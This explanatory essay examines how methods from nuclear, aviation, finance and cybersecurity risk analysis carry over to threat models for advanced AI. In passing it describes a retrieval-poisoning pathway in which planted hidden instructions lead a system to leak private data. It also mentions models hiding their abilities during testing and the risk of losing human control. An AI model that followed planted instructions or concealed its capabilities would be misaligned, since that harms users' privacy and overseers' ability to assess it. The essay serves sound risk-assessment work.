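# Established risk expertise and the novelty of AI in building threat models

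## What a threat model is and how older risk fields build one

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, through what steps, and what stands in the way. Engineers, public health planners and security analysts have long written such descriptions for reactors, epidemics and computer networks, and developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too. Large AI companies usually write them about biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

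The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way for providers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. A company that signs commits to writing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling the risk, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The chapter suggests sources of evidence, including incident databases, forecasts of technical trends and expert panels. It calls for modelling methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" but names none. The company must therefore decide which experts to consult and which methods to trust for a technology that has existed in its present form for only a few years.

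### Hazards, harms and scenarios

A hazard is a source of possible harm; the harm is the injury or damage itself. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses a sea crossing to explain the difference between a hazard and a risk. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the liner has better safeguards.

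A risk scenario is the step-by-step causal path from a hazard to a harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say a scenario should identify the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between in causal order, the barriers that may work or fail, and the harm at the end. AI developers often supply only the hazard. They run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. A model's skill in virology is a hazard, for example, so a high score on a virology test is an input to a risk estimate. But as Touzet and colleagues point out, the score doesn't show who would use the skill, against whom, or what else that person would need.

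The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. Those fields have also struggled to define their terms. In a 1996 talk quoted in O'Reilly's *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan recalled that the young Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk", which gave up after four years. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) instead lists seven acceptable definitions.

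"Threat model" has a narrow sense and a broad one. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term for cases where an adversary means to do harm, and treat threat modelling as one branch of risk modelling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the same distinction because some AI risks involve no clear threat actor. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, use the term more loosely, for dangers that come from the AI system itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) matches their usage to what an international safety standard calls a "hazardous event", meaning an event that can cause harm. The broad sense is more useful for AI because it covers a terrorist using a chatbot, a fault that nobody intended, and a system that takes harmful actions without anyone's instruction.

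### Three questions and an event tree

Kaplan and Garrick reduce risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, … N

They reject the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, but they call for different plans. A threat model alone covers only the first question. A company deciding whether to release an AI model also needs some answer to the other two.

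Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of belief and "frequency" to mean the result of repeated trials. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Probability in this sense applies even to events that have never occurred, as catastrophes usually haven't.

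An event tree is one of the standard tools for finding these probabilities. It starts from a single event and branches forward through what may follow, with a probability on each branch. Rausand, in *Event Tree Analysis*, gives a small example that begins with an explosion, expected once in a hundred years. A fire follows with probability 0.80. If there is a fire, the sprinkler fails with probability 0.01, and the alarm fails with probability 0.001. The frequency of the worst outcome, an uncontrolled fire with no alarm, is the product along its path:

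0.01 × 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00000008 a year, or about once in 12.5 million years.

The other paths work the same way, and the frequencies of the five outcomes add up to the tree's starting frequency of one explosion in a hundred years.

| Outcome after the explosion | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| No fire | 0.002 |
| Controlled fire, alarm sounds | 0.0079 |
| Controlled fire, no alarm | 0.0000079 |
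| Uncontrolled fire, alarm sounds | 0.00008 |
| Uncontrolled fire, no alarm | 0.00000008 |

Every number after the first is conditional on what has already happened along the path. The 0.001 is the chance that the alarm fails given an explosion, a fire and a dead sprinkler, which may be very different from the chance that it fails on an ordinary day. Rausand lists such hidden dependencies among the method's weaknesses, along with common causes, which are single faults that disable several barriers at once. Suppose the sprinkler tends to fail because the explosion has cut the power, and the alarm runs on the same supply, so it fails in half the cases where the sprinkler does. Changing that one number from 0.001 to 0.5 makes the worst outcome 500 times as frequent, or about once in 25,000 years.

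### Failures, pathogens and opponents

Safety engineers describe an accident as a chain of events with barriers along it. Haugen and Rausand's *The Words of Risk Analysis* gives an example. Gas leaks from a flange and the alarm goes off, but the shutdown system fails to stop the flow, and the gas ignites. The firefighting system puts the fire out in about an hour. Nobody is hurt, but the plant loses twenty days of production. Engineers can follow a chain forwards with an event tree, or backwards with a fault tree, which starts from the accident and identifies the smallest combinations of failures that would produce it. The approach is strong largely because parts fail in similar ways many times, so engineers can count the failures. Nuclear power, where probabilistic risk assessment developed, and aviation also compare risk estimates with explicit numerical thresholds. AI developers' safety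 frameworks typically have no such thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In public health the hazard is usually an agent such as a virus, and the harm can grow after the first event is over. One infected person infects others, so the final toll depends on contacts, immunity and how fast anyone responds. Barriers are partial, and planners stack them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which work in combination although none works perfectly alone. Biosecurity planners also ask what a person would need to cause an outbreak on purpose. The list includes the agent, equipment, reagents (which governments can control) and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. Aven and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, between "know-how" and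 "know-that". It matters a good deal for AI because a chatbot can plainly supply know-that, and the dispute is over how much know-how it can supply.

Aven and colleagues define security as the part of safety that concerns "intentional acts by intelligent actors", and security analysts begin by asking who those actors are, what they want, whom they would attack and how. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines its example lists of actors, targets and attack routes into 560 possible scenarios, then narrows them to those that represent the actors well and that past incidents show to be common. Security analysts also deal with adaptive adversaries, who observe the defences and change course. A tree with fixed probabilities represents such adversaries badly. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. An attacker learns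 from failed attempts, so a model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

Threat models for AI already mix these traditions. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta considers how different threat actors could use a model, as a security analyst would. It also starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways that could lead to them, much as a fault tree does. The paper criticizes Meta on engineering grounds, saying it should use event trees or fault trees to break each pathway into its individual steps, and should explain how it draws on experts.

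### Base rates and reference classes

A tree needs numbers, and the obvious place to find them is the past. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to the new one to inform its probability. Kaplan and Garrick show the practice with a turbine trip (an unplanned shutdown of the turbine) at one power plant. The analyst has general engineering knowledge, the plant's own record, and the record of other plants "deemed to be 'similar'". Bayes' theorem combines them. If φ is the unknown yearly rate of trips and E is the plant's own record, then

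p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here p(φ) is the analyst's prior belief about φ, based on general knowledge and the similar plants, and p(E | φ) is the probability of the plant's record if φ were the true rate.

The arithmetic is routine, but deciding which plants count as "similar" is difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new plant has no record of its own. Plants with the same make of turbine have had 5 trips in 100 operating years, a rate of one in twenty years. All plants of the same size have had 200 trips in 1,000 years, a rate of one in five. The choice of class therefore changes the estimate fourfold. For turbines, this matters less over time, because the new plant builds up a record and the starting belief counts for less.

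With AI, the possible reference classes differ much more. An analyst estimating the yearly chance of a biological attack in which an AI model helped could start from all terrorist attacks, most of which involve guns and bombs. The few groups that have tried to make biological weapons are a closer match but a far smaller sample. A third option is earlier technologies that gave many people a specialist's skill, though this class makes sense only to someone who already believes that AI does the same. The analyst has to choose among the three using the scenario, meaning an account of which steps are hard and which of them AI makes easier, because counting cases cannot show which class is right. Even the baseline without AI is uncertain because, as Touzet and colleagues note, data are often missing there too.

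A short record makes risk hard to estimate even when the reference class is clear. Critics of an early American study of reactor safety objected that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category called "other" to the list and giving it a probability like the rest. The evidence about this category is that nothing in it has happened yet, and the strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. If events strike at random at a rate of φ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). A once-in-a-century event would have less than a 1 per cent chance of not occurring in 500 years, so a 500-year record without one is strong evidence that the event is rarer. It would have a 97 per cent chance of not occurring in three years, so a three-year record without one is hardly evidence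 at all. AI also raises the reference-class problem again, because it is unclear whether years without an event under an older model belong in the record of its successor.

### Three meanings of expertise

When analysts lack data, they turn to experts, but "expertise" covers several abilities that one person may not combine. One is knowledge of methods, such as how to build a fault tree or question a panel without leading it. Another is factual knowledge of a domain, such as how hard it is to grow a particular virus. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If someone had asked him whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no, because he lacked the kind of factual knowledge that a domain expert provides.

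Specialists also need to judge probabilities well, so that things they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Forecasters call this calibration. Touzet and colleagues recommend that analysts train specialists in it before asking them for estimates, use a formal procedure to ask the questions, and choose a varied panel so that individual biases average out. The training would be unnecessary if knowledge of a field brought calibration with it. An expert who has just lived through a vivid accident, for example, may overestimate the chance of another because the first comes so easily to mind. Knowledge of a field may also carry over to AI-assisted threats better than a sense of probabilities does. A virologist's knowledge of cell cultures stays true when the person at the bench can consult an AI model, but the virologist's sense of how often amateurs fail is based on amateurs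 who had no such help.

People who build threat models for AI disagree about how much to rely on this older expertise. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two co-authors proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend those of earlier technology unless someone proves otherwise, according to Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021). Some safety engineers object that AI developers borrow established methods without the conditions that made them work, and other researchers hold that AI breaks the assumptions behind those methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) partly supports each side. It finds that advanced AI amplifies existing risks and also brings new kinds of challenges, while the safety practices being developed for it often fit poorly with established risk management.

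## The case for adapting established risk methods to AI

Those who favour borrowing risk methods from older industries can cite nuclear power to answer the common objection that such methods need a long record of failures, which advanced AI doesn't have. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for reactors when no American commercial plant had ever had an accident that released much radioactivity. PRA, which engineers now use routinely, splits accidents into chains of events and combines the probabilities of the links.

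### Estimating accidents that had never happened

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the search for accident probabilities back to the late 1940s. American officials had no reliable way to estimate them then, and some relied on distance instead. A committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed that nobody should live within a certain radius of a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

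For a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium production site, the radius was five miles. The zones around the reactors there extended beyond the site, and the government needed the reactors' plutonium for the Cold War. The committee said that ignorance made such caution necessary.

In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric, which ran the Hanford reactors, suggested treating a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts could then study each link separately and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not produce realistic estimates. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and their data did not suit the calculation. The statisticians and reactor engineers also knew too little about each other's fields. In 1964 the company's staff admitted that they still had no working model.

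Regulators asked whether a nuclear plant could withstand a fixed list of "credible" accidents, which included loss of outside power but not a meteor strike. Designers could use the list to decide which safety features to include, but it gave no probabilities. A 1957 government study calculated alarming consequences for the worst accident at a civilian reactor but could not realistically estimate its likelihood.

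The missing tool, the fault tree, came from the aerospace industry, where engineers had used it on the Minuteman missile programme. John Garrick, who later framed the three questions of risk with Stanley Kaplan, drew a detailed fault tree for a reactor in his doctoral dissertation. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, began a full study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

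Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting accidents, because reactors of the types it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. Even if such reactors melted their cores once every 200 reactor-years on average, an appalling rate, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of a clean record over that period. Nobody could therefore use the record to tell a dangerous design from a very safe one.

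The team instead estimated the risk from the individual failures that could lead to an accident. A large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, which requires a series of failures. In one family of accidents, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, the emergency cooling system fails to replace it, and the containment building eventually fails too. The whole series had never been seen in an American commercial plant, but analysts can estimate the chance of each failure from operating records, component tests and, where those are lacking, judgement. They use fault trees to find the chance that each safety system fails, and event trees to join the failures in order.

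The study estimated that, with 100 plants operating, a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion, compared with one in two million for lightning. Its charts showed an error range of about a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities. The table comparing reactors with lightning gave no range, although the lightning figure came from counting deaths and the reactor figure from combining estimates. After a review group reported on the study in September 1978, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, where these comparisons appeared, and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

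In 1979, equipment failures and human errors combined to cause the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Touzet and colleagues note that traditional analysis had struggled to predict such combinations, which the new methods could model well. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400 had already identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and the study's credibility recovered. However, the accident was better evidence that the study had examined the right scenarios than that its numbers were right, since a single accident can't confirm a figure such as one in five billion.

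This history shows that risk analysts don't need to wait for accidents before they begin assessing AI risks. It is weaker evidence that the method will work for AI, because Rasmussen's team studied a machine that could be divided into components, each with its own failure rate. More than twenty years also passed between General Electric's first attempt and the finished study, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

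### Four traits of AI risk and their precedents

Malcolm Murray, who also worked on the paper by Touzet and colleagues, supports borrowing from other industries but rules out nuclear power as a guide to fast-moving risk because reactor technology changes slowly. In *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he acknowledges that no other field shares all four distinctive traits of AI risk, but he finds a precedent for each trait.

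Murray criticizes many AI engineers for beginning with the technology and neglecting the risk. Because they don't work out full scenarios, they may underestimate the risk by ignoring why anyone would want to cause harm, or expect too much harm too soon by ignoring the ordinary obstacles in society.

AI risk changes quickly because a new model can make earlier calculations obsolete. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o3 model broke records in mathematics, coding and reasoning, after many observers had said that year that progress was stalling. Murray cites finance as a precedent, since a financial firm can lose millions in seconds. Financial institutions give each type of risk a single owner, who keeps up with new threats and meets the other owners regularly in a committee. An AI company could do the same for malware, discrimination or national security. This would help the company react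 faster but wouldn't improve its estimates. Financial firms also broadly understand how their markets work, whereas a new AI model may do things that its predecessor couldn't do at all.

Most AI risks also involve an adversary, whether a person who misuses a model or an AI agent that takes unwanted actions. For these risks, Murray draws on a cybersecurity framework called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which separates the strength of the attacker from that of the defence. For AI, the analysis would cover the model, its tools, its intended and unintended users, and its safeguards. Cybersecurity's problem may be the closest to AI's, but its numbers are not especially good. Touzet and colleagues point out that many organizations don't publish data on breaches, and that attackers adapt, so models of past attacks soon go out of date. Analysts who use FAIR also often assume that risk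 factors are independent and that extreme losses are very rare, which can cause them to miss the largest losses.

AI could cause many kinds of harm, from abusive images to biological weapons. A mining company can plan around fairly simple machinery accidents, but a large enterprise has to deal with lawsuits, broken supply chains and staff disputes all at once. Murray therefore recommends enterprise risk management, particularly its use of two audit teams, one inside the organization and one outside. In practice, the outside team may not be very independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes stop bad results from being published.

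AI can harm people who have no connection with the company that developed it. If a terrorist uses a model to develop a biological weapon, society bears the damage. Environmental assessors often deal with this kind of harm. They consider health, ecological and economic damage together, and give different weights to different types of evidence. Harm to outsiders is also a reason not to let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the government sets the limit, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

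### A probability for an AI scenario

Apart from FAIR, Murray's suggestions mostly concern how to organize people and evidence, and they don't produce probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a procedure that does. The procedure starts with the system's "aspects", which fall under four headings. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge covers subjects such as biochemistry. Affordances are what the system's surroundings let it do, such as use the internet. Impact domains are where the harm would occur, such as public infrastructure or people's health.

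Assessors go through the aspects one at a time. For each, they hold the others fixed, imagine this one at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, where the system does an unwanted thing well, and from incompetence, where it does a wanted thing badly. This systematic search should take them beyond the few familiar dangers. An assessor who began with those might test a model's knowledge of virology and never ask what could happen once the model can read a company's files.

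Next, the assessors trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one example from the paper, a system adds outside documents to its store of knowledge, and an attacker plants one with hidden instructions. Later, while handling a routine query, the system retrieves that document and forwards private data to an unauthorized person. Assessors can build such a pathway forwards from the system or backwards from the harm. They can also consider how harm spreads, for example when many hospitals adopt similar models and all acquire the same bias.

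The assessors then place each scenario in one of six bands for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine bands for likelihood. The most likely band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the least likely covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A standard table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The summary uses the highest level in each group of aspects, so that many mild scenarios don't obscure a severe one.

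To find the likelihood, assessors split the scenario into steps. In simplified form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Take an invented case in which criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital network and shut it down within a year. Suppose the assessors see a 50 per cent chance that the model is good enough at hacking to matter. If it is, they see a 10 per cent chance that a group tries this, and if a group tries, a 2 per cent chance that it succeeds. Then

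P = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The precision is misleading. If the assessors would accept anything from 25 to 100 per cent for the capability, from 2 to 50 per cent for misuse and from 0.4 to 10 per cent for success, the product ranges from one in 50,000 to one in 20. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact figures because the ranges are this wide.

They also tell assessors to consider how the steps depend on each other and how many opportunities each step has. If misuse in the hospital case involves fifty attempts instead of one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the total rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 31. The total would be higher still if the attackers learned from one attempt to the next.

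An estimate is useful for a decision when there is a limit to compare it with. Campos and colleagues want each developer to link three things: the risk it will tolerate, a measure of the model's dangerous abilities, and a measure of how well its safeguards work. Any two of these determine the third. If the tolerable risk in the hospital case is one in 100 a year and the model's abilities stay as they are, the safeguards must cut the chance of misuse from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. The developer can test whether they do.

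Splitting the estimate also shows where people disagree. Two assessors may both say "one in 1,000", one because the model seems too weak and the other because few criminals seem interested. A new test of the model's hacking skill should change the first assessor's mind but not the second's. These benefits don't depend on the final number being right, which matters because the procedure has no track record. When the paper appeared, its tool was an early version of a spreadsheet in initial user testing.

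### Asking experts for the missing numbers

For most steps in an AI scenario there is little data, so the estimates have to come from experts. Analysts in the nuclear industry have the same problem and rely on structured elicitation, a formal procedure for questioning a panel. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a version in which each expert first makes an estimate alone. The panel then discusses the estimates, everyone estimates again, and the analysts combine the second-round estimates. Working alone at first makes it harder for one confident expert to determine everyone's estimate. In a related procedure, the Delphi method, the experts stay anonymous and a facilitator shares their reasons with the group.

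To reduce overconfidence, the experts also follow a four-step format from an established procedure, the IDEA protocol. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and states how confident they are that the range contains the answer. This is a lot of work, because a risk model can have tens of parameters and each needs an estimate at five levels of AI capability. With twenty parameters, each expert would give a hundred estimates in each round.

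*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses a panel of cybersecurity experts to connect a model's scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with the probability that attackers complete one step of a cyberattack. The researchers showed the experts increasingly difficult tasks and asked, for each level of difficulty, how likely attackers would be to complete the step if they had a model that could solve tasks at that level.

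Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts expect attackers to succeed 20 per cent of the time without AI, 25 per cent with a model that solves only the easy tasks, and 45 per cent with one that solves the hardest. A developer whose next model solves the hardest tasks can then put 0.45 on that branch of the event tree without reconvening the panel. This lets the developer use a capability evaluation to estimate risk, at least for one step.

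The study presents this as a preliminary demonstration and suggests trying more participants and longer discussion. Researchers have since used a broader version of the approach to build nine risk models for cyberattacks, and others have applied similar methods to bioterrorism. But the curve that converts scores to probabilities records what experts believe, and Touzet and colleagues list the difficulty of checking such beliefs externally as one of the method's drawbacks. The scale can also reach its upper limit, so that two models that both solve the hardest tasks get the same probability even if one is far more capable. Touzet and colleagues accept that risk modelling may work less well as models become too capable for the tests to measure, or if models routinely hide their abilities during testing.

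Still, a stated number has an advantage over a general impression, because later evidence can contradict it. If incident reports showed attackers completing the step 80 per cent of the time, analysts would know which figure to change and could recalculate everything that depends on it.

### Fixed guarantees alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared five mature industries and found that each combines probability estimates with deterministic analysis. In its strict form, deterministic analysis requires a system to withstand a given event, however unlikely that event is.

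| Industry | Deterministic part | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive listed accidents. If a coolant pipe breaks, for example, emergency cooling must still protect the core despite the worst single failure of a safety system | Estimates for thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
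| Finance | Banks undergo tests against fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession | Estimates of how much a bank could lose, and how often |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score the severity of known flaws, largely leaving aside their likelihood | Simulated losses in money per year |
| Submarines | Tests and records must show that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

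Nuclear power and aviation started with fixed requirements and added probabilities because following the rules did not prevent accidents in which people, procedures and machines interacted. The US Navy's submarine safety programme still does not certify a boat based on a probabilistic assessment, because nobody can verify one. However, submarine engineers do use probabilities for new equipment that has no verified evidence yet. That is an encouraging precedent for AI, although a submarine's new equipment sits inside a hull that has passed its tests.

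Cybersecurity is the weakest support for the claim that every industry has firm guarantees. Companies use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first, but the scores don't guarantee any level of security. This exception is especially relevant to AI because cybersecurity is the industry whose opponents and software most resemble AI's.

Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero and that developers should have to prove it, though they admit that developers of today's models can't. A nuclear engineer can choose a finite list of accidents and use physical laws to show that the plant survives them. Developers of a general-purpose model can hardly write such a list, because people use the model for countless tasks and it may have unexpected abilities. The model may also find a way around a safety rule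 that looked sound. Some of the worst outcomes, such as a loss of human control over AI, are impossible to test directly. And because developers train models on data instead of designing their inner parts, they have no complete design to check.

This is a large concession, because in a reactor, probabilities add detail to a minimum level of safety that engineers have established by other means. For AI, the estimates would have to establish safety on their own, and an estimate can't show that a probability is zero. Touzet and colleagues respond by calling for urgent research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe. Some safety engineers go further and say that the borrowed methods are misleading.

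The case for using the methods anyway depends on what companies do without them. Campos and colleagues observe that even if a developer states no tolerable level of risk, it still chooses one through the safeguards it does or doesn't apply, and most outsiders can't tell what it is. If a developer makes a rough estimate and writes down its assumptions, people can at least criticize it. This is a good argument for making estimates, but it doesn't show that a low estimate is enough to justify releasing a model.

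### What the EU code asks for and what is missing

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must model systemic risks, but they can largely choose how to report the results. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a company may give its estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate form, and may use words or numbers. It could rate a risk "moderate", or it could give a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, which would be much easier to disprove from later events.

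The code is more specific about margins for error. A company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must allow for three ways its estimate could be too low. The model may improve after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out its full abilities, and people may get round the safeguards. The code also calls for independent outside assessors under certain conditions, and for monitoring after release.

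The same review shows that the methods for meeting these demands are immature. Researchers have no agreed way to make a set of scenarios comprehensive enough, or to represent how the scenarios affect one another. There is also little evidence about safeguards, because many are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. A nuclear analyst can estimate with some confidence how often a backup pump fails to start, but an AI developer can't yet do this for a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

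Even when analysts have evidence, they have trouble combining it. A developer may hold test scores, data on how customers use the model, incident reports, and studies of uplift (how much using the model improves a person's performance). The review finds no established method for combining these in one risk model. Incident databases also rely on voluntary reports, so they may favour events that attracted attention over those that were most likely or most severe. Expert elicitation can fill some of the gaps, but researchers have done little to establish when it is appropriate for AI and where it fails.

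The review classifies the comprehensiveness of risk models as a problem on which scientists lack consensus, so further research within the existing approach might settle it. It classifies two other problems as misfits with traditional risk management or challenges to it: how to combine different kinds of evidence, and how to present an estimate clearly without hiding its uncertainty. A company could therefore follow the established procedure faithfully and still have no sound way to decide which cell of the risk matrix a scenario belongs in.

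## The safety engineers' objection that methods are borrowed without their conditions

Some safety engineers agree that established methods apply to AI but argue that AI developers have adopted the names of well-known techniques without the conditions that make them work. One of these engineers, Heidy Khlaaf, made this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The paper reappeared in 2026, but the security firm Trail of Bits published it in March 2023, six months before Anthropic issued its first safety framework, so the paper's examples come from early proposals for testing AI models.

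Khlaaf begins with the word "safety", which many AI researchers use to mean alignment. To a safety engineer, a system can do exactly what its makers intend and still be dangerous. For example, a self-driving car has to move into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another driver, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane by cutting in on other drivers would meet the first requirement but break the second.

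### Three borrowed techniques

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a machine part by part and ask how each part can fail and what the failure would do to the rest of the machine. They need to know what each part is for and how often it fails. The technique suits hardware because parts fail at random, for example through wear or radiation, and engineers can measure the rate.

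Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions can produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. If a certain wording gets round a model's safeguards, it may work on every copy of the model. A failure rate per hour would be a poor measure of that risk, which depends on how soon someone finds the wording and how many people then use it. Engineers can inspect the design of ordinary software to see what it should do. But as Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns, so assessors can't list its parts and their functions as they would for a pump.

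The technique also misses accidents in which every part works. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an analysis of a new missile defence system. It found so many ways for the system to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios all the components were doing what their designers intended, so fault trees could not have found them. Leveson used a different method, which starts from the commands that would be unsafe and looks for anything that could cause the system to issue them. The probabilistic procedure of Wisakanto and colleagues avoids part of this problem because its assessors also look for harm from things a system does well, though they still have to put a probability on each step.

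Khlaaf makes a different objection to security threat modelling, which looks for ways an outsider could steal, alter or disable a system. Analysts need to know the system's design, what is worth protecting in it and who might attack it. Some AI researchers proposed paying people to report harmful behaviour in models, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws, and ranking the reports with a security scoring method called DREAD. Khlaaf replies that security is about protecting a system from outside threats, whereas safety is about preventing the harm a system does to the world around it. A hiring model that rejects qualified women does harm without any attacker. The scores are also subjective, and they mean even less when nobody has said what the model is for, because a flaw that makes a model confuse two drugs hardly matters in a video game but could kill someone in a hospital.

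Khlaaf would still use threat modelling inside a wider safety assessment, because an attack can be one cause of harm. Deliberate misuse fits neither security nor safety very well. A terrorist who gets help from a chatbot defeats the system's protections, as in a security breach, but the victims are outsiders, as in a safety accident.

In cybersecurity, red teaming means staging a realistic attack on an organization to see whether its defenders notice and respond. It needs a working organization with real defenders. In AI, the term usually means probing a model for harmful answers, which the developer later uses to update the model. This doesn't measure whether anyone would detect an attack in progress. Khlaaf considers it closer to stress testing, in which engineers push a system to the edge of its normal conditions and beyond. But if nobody has defined those conditions, testers can report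 the harmful answers they found but not how much of the relevant range they covered, so a test that finds none is hard to interpret.

### Bounding the conditions of use

Khlaaf's remedy comes from self-driving cars, whose engineers write an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm, so assessors use the description to determine which conditions to consider. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard test for aircraft in general.

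For an AI system, the description would cover the field of use, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, protected characteristics such as race, and the organization's assets. Assessors go through the combinations of these and record the hazards. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that detects skin cancer but was trained on too few images of darker skin. The record includes the trigger (someone uses the program on a patient with darker skin), the source (the training data) and the effect (a missed cancer). Khlaaf rates the hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. After the developers make changes, the assessors rate it again.

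With such a record, the developer knows what to test and a hospital knows when not to trust the program. Neither could learn this from a general score for image recognition. But the approach takes a lot of work, since Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use and lists 17 broad fields, from law to defence. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of harm out of scope and acknowledges that many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software don't transfer to machine learning. Defining the limits of use therefore helps more with Kaplan and Garrick's first question, what can happen, than with their second, how likely it is.

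### Who sets the limit

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have been setting the limit of acceptable risk without the right to do so. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks of everyday life.

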